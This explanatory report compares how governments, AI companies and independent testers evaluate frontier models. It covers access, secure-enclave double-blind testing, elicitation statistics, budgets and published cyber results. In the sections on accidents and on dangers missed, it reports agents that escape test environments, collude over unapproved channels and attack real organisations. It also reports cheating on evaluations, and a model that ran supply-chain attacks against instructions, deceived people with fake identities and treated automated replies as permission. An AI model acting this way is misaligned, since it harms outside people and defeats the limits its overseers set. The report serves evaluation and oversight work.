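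Some tests have been too short to meet even AL1, the lowest level, however good the testers' access to the model was. Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outside testers of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. The label "best practice" for AL1 therefore overstates how much time testers got in these cases.

Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2. They have some evidence, since companies have already let outsiders train models on their own data, change how a model picks tokens, and see token probabilities. But the companies gave these kinds of access to different people at different times, which is easier than giving all of them to every tester before every major release. The paper relies on public information, so some testers may have had better access than it records.

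### What testers receive in practice

Developers have all the access listed in the table and can begin testing months before anyone else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes tests on several versions saved during training, including helpful-only ones. Developers also set their own launch dates, though they may still run short of time to test before a launch.

CAISI has good access for an outside tester. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. "Frequently" may not mean always, and NIST doesn't say which companies, if any, made exceptions or how long CAISI had with each model.

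UK AISI has published more about its tests, so its access is easier to judge. It regularly tests models with their filters switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how they work, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had also given a tester white-box access.

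UK AISI can still lack the access it needs to test the final version of a model. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final version, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That conclusion is a little harsh if other outside testers did confirm the fix, but OpenAI itself reported their findings.

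Independent testers usually get less access. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could infer that it had probably not made a serious mistake, but it could not use the assurance to check OpenAI's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers offer more, they usually write a separate contract for each tester, rarely publish the terms, and can influence the timing and scope of the work.

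Those contracts are private, so any comparison is incomplete. The published examples suggest that the two government institutes get models with fewer restrictions and more detail about safeguards than private testers, but they don't show that the institutes get more time. UK AISI had the same few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Apollo.

### Why governments get deeper access

Official status does not fully explain who gets access, because access is uneven within the US government. In April 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, did not have it. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access only in June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Intelligence agencies and central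 banks outside the United States worried about being left behind, although UK AISI had the model. These examples are an imperfect guide to access for testing, since many agencies wanted Mythos for their own work and not to assess its risks.

Security is a better reason in some cases. Only the government can provide a facility for testing a model on classified questions, and CAISI's agreements now allow for this (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). But developers don't seem to demand perfect security. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and found that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Later that year, OpenAI still let the institute run GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled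 in the Zero Energy test. The institute had tightened its security by then, though it said on 1 October that work remained.

Bargaining power probably matters more in the United States. The government buys AI models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration persuaded OpenAI to restrict a release. It can also punish a company, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, before the reports that the NSA was using Mythos. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", both to acquire the technology and to test it. A company that hopes to sell to the NSA has a commercial reason to agree. Kosiba would not confirm that any developer had shared an unreleased model.

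A government's power to buy from a company or restrict its sales doesn't explain Britain's access nearly as well, because the British government has much less influence over American companies. UK AISI's technical reputation and early relationships with developers are more likely explanations. A private tester could build a similar reputation and similar relationships, but it couldn't gain a government's power over purchases and sales.

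### What developers risk by sharing

Theft of the weights is the worst outcome for a developer. Someone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters, train away its refusals, and keep using it after the company discovers the theft. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI responded to the model's cyber abilities by encrypting its saved versions and tightening access to them, even inside the company. Each extra copy at a tester's site weakens this protection. If every site had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, keeping copies at four sites instead of one would raise the company's risk from 2% to nearly 8%.

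Testers can leak valuable information even if they never have the weights. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and detailed white-box access may let testers reconstruct some of the weights. A list of successful jailbreaks would help criminals. Testers who work for several companies may carry one company's methods to another without meaning to, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. UK AISI's July incident shows that a reduced-safeguard model can cause trouble outside the laboratory even when nobody has stolen it and everyone involved means well.

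Government systems are also attractive targets. Hackers stole the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that came to light in 2015. An agency that held unreleased models from five companies, and notes on how to defeat their safeguards, would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies. Companies suffer breaches too. Transformer cites a leak involving Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that Anthropic's security was not good enough for a model with such dangerous abilities.

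If testers work at the developer's premises or connect to its servers, the weights don't have to be moved. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. These measures protect the company well but do little to protect the tester. Questions sent to a company's servers normally arrive as readable text, so the company could learn what the tester is worried about.

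A government can ask a model about weapons without showing its questions to the company that built it by hosting the model in its own classified facility, as the US government did when the NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment. But the company then has to trust the government with its model, and specialists without security clearances cannot take part.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

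In both arrangements, the choice is about who takes the risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the tester. There is some support for Fenkell's worry that models learn from the tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. A leak from a national-security test could also reveal secrets about weapons.

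OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, is trying to remove the need for either side to take this risk. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several techniques that OpenMined's software uses. They include secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, and methods for computing a joint result from inputs that the parties keep secret from each other.

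Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They start an enclave running a simple program that both have read. Each checks that the enclave is running only that program, then sends in a balance. The program outputs who is richer, deletes the balances and shuts down.

An AI test replaces the two balances with a model and a set of questions. It works like this:

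1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. It signs this with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
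4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real material over encrypted connections. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with any trade secrets blacked out. OpenMined's software checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
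7. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should have them.

Step 6 is needed because AI companies and testers often want to hide some of their code, whereas the millionaires can both read the whole program. A company can hide how it combines basic mathematical operations, because the operations themselves are public and cannot leak the tester's questions.

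The method still requires some trust. The cloud company that owns the computer and the chip's manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. A flaw in the chip or the approved software could also expose the data.

The first trial of the approach showed little about how it would work with real secrets. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested it across Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, as described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, but the model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither side had a confidential asset at stake.

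Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, for a pilot that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August. The model ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry and academic group that builds AI benchmarks. The topics included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested it with questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

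The pilot showed that a company and an outside tester can run such a test on material they both want to protect. But the test was less private than the seven steps suggest. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the engineers could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild one layer of the system software exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and part of the checking system, which required a lot of trust in the organisation that was not supposed to see the questions. A tester could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud and an independent checking service.

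The pilot also tested the easiest kind of access. Its questions mainly measured how well Gemini's safeguards prevented harmful answers, not how much the model could do without them. Enclaves could in principle support white-box testing too, if the developer approved code that examined the model's activations and released only a summary. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many chips working together. A test like Zero Energy would be harder still, because the model has to act on a whole simulated network for hours, and the designers would have to bring that network inside the protected system or connect it safely. Legal agreements and code review take most of the effort and cause most of the delay, while encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work.

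CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before Google announced its pilot, in which CAISI took no part. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason why models or test questions may have to stay secret. But the only uses it mentions are to measure AI's effects on productivity and the workforce, which are much less sensitive subjects than weapons. To use the method for nuclear questions, officials would have to agree to put Restricted Data into an enclave, and would probably have to insist that the computer be in a government facility. The company could then send its model there without giving officials a readable copy, and officials could test it without showing the company their questions.

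## Running the tests: skill, staff, money and safe test conditions

An enclave can keep a tester's questions secret, but the tester still has to work hard enough to find out what the model can do. The main argument for private testing is that AI companies and specialist firms are better at this than government agencies. A developer's engineers know which prompts and tools suit their model and where it tends to get stuck. They also have the computing power to run long tests and repeat them on each version saved during training, while an outside agency may see one version for a few days.

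Even some people who want a stronger government role accept much of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in May 2026 for increasing CAISI's budget several-fold. But it also wrote that "industry already excels at general capability evaluations", and its plan assigns few CAISI staff to them. Under the plan, CAISI would concentrate on tests that draw on the government's own data, expertise and facilities, and would run some general tests as an independent check on the companies.

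The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls the federal government "structurally unable" to meet its AI needs. It blames low pay, slow hiring, and procurement rules that make new tools hard to adopt.

Another argument for outsiders is that many competing teams may find better ways to use a model than a single team would. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried this by opening two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000, to teams using AI. The AI teams finished in the top 5% of the smaller competition and the top 10% of the larger one, for a total of $7,500 in prize money. They propose such bounties as a complement to in-house work. The method is cheap, but it suits released models best, because developers would not give thousands of strangers an unreleased model with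 its safeguards off. A government could also pay the bounties itself.

### Why effort changes the answer

Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 64%

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, a tester who makes 5 attempts has only a 23% chance of seeing it succeed, and needs 59 attempts to reach 95%. A poorly resourced tester may therefore miss an ability that a persistent attacker would find.

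A few failures are also weak evidence that a model is safe. A tester might start out thinking it equally likely that the model succeeds on 5% of attempts or never succeeds. After 5 failures, the tester should still put the chance that the model has the ability at 44%. That chance falls to 26% after 20 failures and to just under 5% after 59.

Skill can replace much of this repetition. If better prompts and tools raised a capable model's success rate from 5% to 50%, 5 failures would bring the tester's estimate down to 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the value of a failed test depends on the gap between how often the method would succeed if the model were dangerous and how often it would succeed if the model were not. When that gap is wide, a few attempts can be enough to reach a conclusion.

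The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep trying. If a model misunderstands the task in the same way every time, 20 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. A failed intrusion may also alert the defenders, and the attacker has to know which attempt worked.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answers are right. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI hard tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and other expert subjects, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Depending on the version of the experiment, they told the models either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage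 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

This suggests that extra attempts may help a hacker, who often sees at once whether a break-in has worked, more than someone following a long laboratory procedure. But the feedback experiment included neither hacking nor weapons-related biology, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

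In cybersecurity tests, results depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. For a study published in March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the one before.

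UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours at the same success rate. The low limit also made the improvement between models look smaller, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, progress was about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget.

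Spending more on a test doesn't always raise a model's score much. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget for a software benchmark added about the same. Testers therefore have to find the point where a model's score stops rising. On UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even one of the best-funded testers in the world had measured only the minimum the models could do.

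Besides buying more tokens, attackers can improve the agent itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that 8 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, was enough to improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% without outside help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between versions of a model. A careless test of this year's model could therefore produce a lower score than a careful test of last year's.

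### Money, staff and pay

Tokens are a small part of the cost of these tests. UK AISI's attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550 per model. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000 at the median price, but the range had taken five months to build.

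Most of the money goes on people. In IFP's budget for CAISI, computing costs only 8% as much as staff and overheads. IFP says elicitation takes a lot of experimenting, and evaluators then have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it really solved the problem, or whether it failed because the question was faulty.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer's figure for CAISI included part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

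The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, has proposed a larger centre with its own high-security computers. The group's paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that the centre would cost $67–155 million a year, after a large initial outlay.

| CAISI funding | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Annual allocation | $10 million | Associated Press, November 2026 |
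| Allocation plus that year's share of the loan | About $15 million | IFP, May 2026 |
| Ceiling on what a bill in Congress could authorise | $20 million | Transformer, July 2026 |
| White House request for the 2027 financial year | $27 million | IFP, May 2026 |
| Estimated need to carry out all its tasks | $84 million | IFP, May 2026 |
| Proposed larger centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | FAS |

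IFP assumes that a technical employee earns about $195,000 and costs the government $350,000 in all. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or contractors. The same $10 million would have to cover tests of American and foreign models, work on standards, and the rest of the centre's duties.

The government also has trouble competing for those people. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that researchers who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often earn twice the maximum pay of most government workers. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of the federal scale at around $250,000. CAISI can exceed the normal limits for a few senior posts, but it still relies on people who will accept much less money to work in public service.

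Transformer reported in July 2026 that CAISI's technical talent was widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended.

Keeping a director has been harder. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the centre. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The turnover raises questions about independence, and it also makes recruitment harder, because specialists who would have to take a pay cut to join need to be persuaded that their jobs will last.

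Private-sector capacity is harder to measure. Gray Swan's community of red-teamers is far larger than any government team, but a member who enters an occasional contest can't replace a full-time engineer who spends months building a test. The developers pay well and own the computers, but a rich company can still have an overworked testing team, and its wealth isn't evidence of how much it spends on testing for national-security risks.

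### What Britain's experience suggests

UK AISI is evidence that government testers need not be weak. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. They include over 100 technical specialists, some of whom used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AI Directory's *uk ai security institute model for government ai testing*. Its researchers also led the study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues, so a government body is doing some of the most useful work on the skill that private testers are supposed to have.

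The companies also use the institute's findings. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies chose not to mention.

The American weakness therefore seems to result mostly from funding and politics. Britain has shown that a government can hire good testers if it pays for them and leaves them in their jobs. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending, ten times what IFP is asking for. But money alone wouldn't have kept Burns. He had the experience at a leading AI company that the government finds hard to recruit, and his removal was reportedly connected to that experience.

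UK AISI doesn't do everything itself either. It worked with Irregular on token budgets and with SpecterOps on Zero Energy. The United States could similarly buy skill from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run bodies that work for a government sponsor. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* names MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory among those that already have experience in AI and cybersecurity.

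Developers can test every version of a model as they train it. Even with better funding, an outside institute would need staff inside each company, or constant access to its systems, to do the same. Developers are probably the best choice for routine retesting, with outsiders repeating enough of the work to catch mistakes.

### Accidents during tests

Testers also need the skill to stop a model from harming anyone during a test. According to The Vanguard USA, several AI companies said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments. UK AISI also had an accident.

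In the largest known case, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July. METR, which investigated, reported that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

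At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured those tests.

UK AISI's accident, which came to light on 28 July, had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agents had not broken out of anything. AISI ran 122 attempts at cyber challenges with seven models, and in 10 of them (about 8%) agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could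 use.

The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026). The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. OpenAI took longer, tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended.

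These cases don't show that either sector is safer, because there are too few of them and the organisations counted different things. OpenAI counted agents, Anthropic counted victims and UK AISI counted individual actions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI asked people to interpret its incident "with caution and nuance". The 8% rate comes from one evaluation with unusual settings, so it is weak evidence about other tests.

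The accidents show that safety and realism conflict. Switching off a model's safeguards or connecting it to the internet makes a test more informative but an accident more likely. Companies and institutes both face this trade-off, even when they are well run.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST's CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), the NSA and CISA published guidance on such accidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance draws partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests.

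The guidance uses the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) and defines an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The limits can be implicit, and the agent doesn't have to harm anyone outside. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count as uninstructed. UK AISI's accident would probably qualify, even though its agents never escaped and their attempts failed. The guidance also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

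The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. Prepare. Give agents only the access that their task requires, and state the limits of the task clearly. Where possible, use computers that are wiped or discarded after one test, and let agents reach only approved internet addresses through a monitored gateway. Rehearse the response to an incident, and have outside auditors assess the controls.
2. Detect. Watch for activity outside the permitted area, for example by planting markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Test the monitoring system by attacking it.
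3. Respond. Shut agents down if they act in unintended ways or if the monitoring fails. Keep the model's weights and the test environment for as long as investigators need them.
4. Recover. Check that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting the agents.
5. Report. Tell the people affected, meet any legal duty to report, and voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

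The most important advice is to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The models in Zero Energy did this with the misconfigured router. A small mistake in the set-up may now let an agent get out of the test environment, as well as spoiling the score.

A list of approved addresses might well have prevented UK AISI's accident, since its agents could have reached fewer real people and organisations. But it would also have made the challenge less like a real attack. The guidance recommends such a list only "where possible", so testers decide how much realism is worth the risk.

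Following the guidance properly is expensive. A developer or a well-funded institute can spread the cost of secure networks, monitoring staff and rehearsals over many tests, but a small independent tester may need nearly the same protection for only a few. It could avoid much of the expense by working inside a developer's or a government's secure facility, though it would depend on its host to run the controls.

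## What government, company and independent tests have found

If one kind of tester were much better than the others, published results ought to show it. There are published cases of testers reaching different answers about the same model, and of one tester finding a danger that another had missed. In most of these cases, though, the testers had different versions of the model, set different tasks or used different amounts of computing, so the one that reports the higher score is not necessarily the better tester.

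### One model, five testers

The tests of GPT-5.5, which five organisations carried out in the spring of 2026, come closest to a fair comparison. OpenAI published its own results in the model's system card, along with summaries of the findings from Irregular, SecureBio and the two government institutes.

| Tester | Version tested | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own model | 15 attacks on simulated networks, 16 attempts at each | Passed 14 (GPT-5.4 passed 11) |
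| Irregular | Not stated | Short hacking tasks and 11 longer scenarios | Solved every short task and 7 longer ones (GPT-5.4 solved 5 longer ones) |
| UK AISI | Near-final version, plus one with fewer refusals | Short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack | Solved 90.5% of expert tasks within five attempts, and the full attack once in 10 |
| CAISI | Near-final version, plus one with fewer refusals | Hacking puzzles, a search for software flaws, questions from experts, biology scenarios | Better at hacking than earlier GPT models, no broad increase in biology; no figures |
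| SecureBio | Two pre-release versions with filters off | Biology questions, multi-step tasks and conversations | Beat all expert scores on the questions; less conclusive on the multi-step tasks |

The four organisations that tested hacking all found GPT-5.5 stronger than earlier models, but their results give very different impressions of how much stronger. CAISI's experts saw a "marginal" improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. In Irregular's longer scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts on average, against 9% for GPT-5.4, and the average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7. In UK AISI's tests of single attempts at expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and an earlier model 52%, with margins of error of 16 and 19 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

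Some of the variation comes from how testers score the models. OpenAI passes a model on a scenario if any of its 16 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 64% of the longer scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to an attacker who gets a single chance.

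OpenAI also ran the test that mattered most in its decision about how dangerous the model was. It had GPT-5.5 spend days at a time looking for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack, and partly for that reason OpenAI placed it below its highest danger level. The card's summaries of outside work describe no test on that scale.

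The outside testers explained more about what their results meant for attackers and targets. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or a moderately skilled hacker, though its tests did not include people using the model. It also thought the model was still poor at avoiding detection. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to take over a small, weakly defended network if someone had already given it access.

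### What ten attempts can show

Some of the most widely quoted results in the field come from The Last Ones, UK AISI's test of a 32-step cyberattack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

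Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The method used to calculate this interval produces a range that includes the true rate at least 95% of the time. A model with a true rate of 7% would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times.

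| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, in OpenAI's card | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, in May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The completed attacks alone are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. The two versions completed nine between them, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

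The improvement is more likely to be real because the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version never finished it because it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers.

The same problem affects comparisons between testers. If a private firm had run the first version of Mythos Preview through The Last Ones and seen 1 or 6 successes in 10 attempts, its result wouldn't have contradicted UK AISI's. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 went from 1 success in 10 to 3 in 10. A different version or set-up might explain that change, but so might luck. Testers also have to check that each success is genuine, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

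### What the developers found in the same models

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark, and the model solved every puzzle in all 10 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about the best models. On CyberGym, which contains 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the flaws, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

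Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and told it to turn one into a working exploit. There were 250 trials, far more than UK AISI ran, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the trials are weaker evidence of the model's range than their number suggests. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models. Overall it could exploit four distinct bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, including the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

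According to the same system card, Mythos Preview could also find previously unknown flaws in real software with little human help. Anthropic restricted the model's release because of its cyber abilities. UK AISI's test was still useful because it showed that the model could connect many steps into one long attack, which tests of single flaws cannot show.

The card also has a section on outside cyber tests that doesn't name the testers. It describes a private corporate network that no other model had beaten and that would take an expert "over 10 hours". The network closely resembles The Last Ones, which UK AISI says would take about 20 hours. The card alone doesn't show whether a government or a private company ran the test.

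All three kinds of tester also examined GPT-6 Astra, and they again broadly agreed. OpenAI reported that the model broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". In UK AISI's tests, Astra beat Zero Energy in every completed run.

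The government institute had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI had published its own alarming results three months earlier. Publication dates don't show who knew first, but they don't support the idea that developers are always the last to admit that a model is dangerous.

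The British government added knowledge of real company networks that OpenAI, the developer, would have struggled to supply. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided, Help Net Security reported. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, which he could not have learned from a test on a simulated network.

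### Dangers that one tester found and another missed

In September 2026, UK AISI published a test that comes close to showing a government finding something a developer had missed. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted area. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

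Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

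The two percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time, so this comparison is much firmer than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The test's weakness is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI therefore says only that the model could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside a simulation, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block it.

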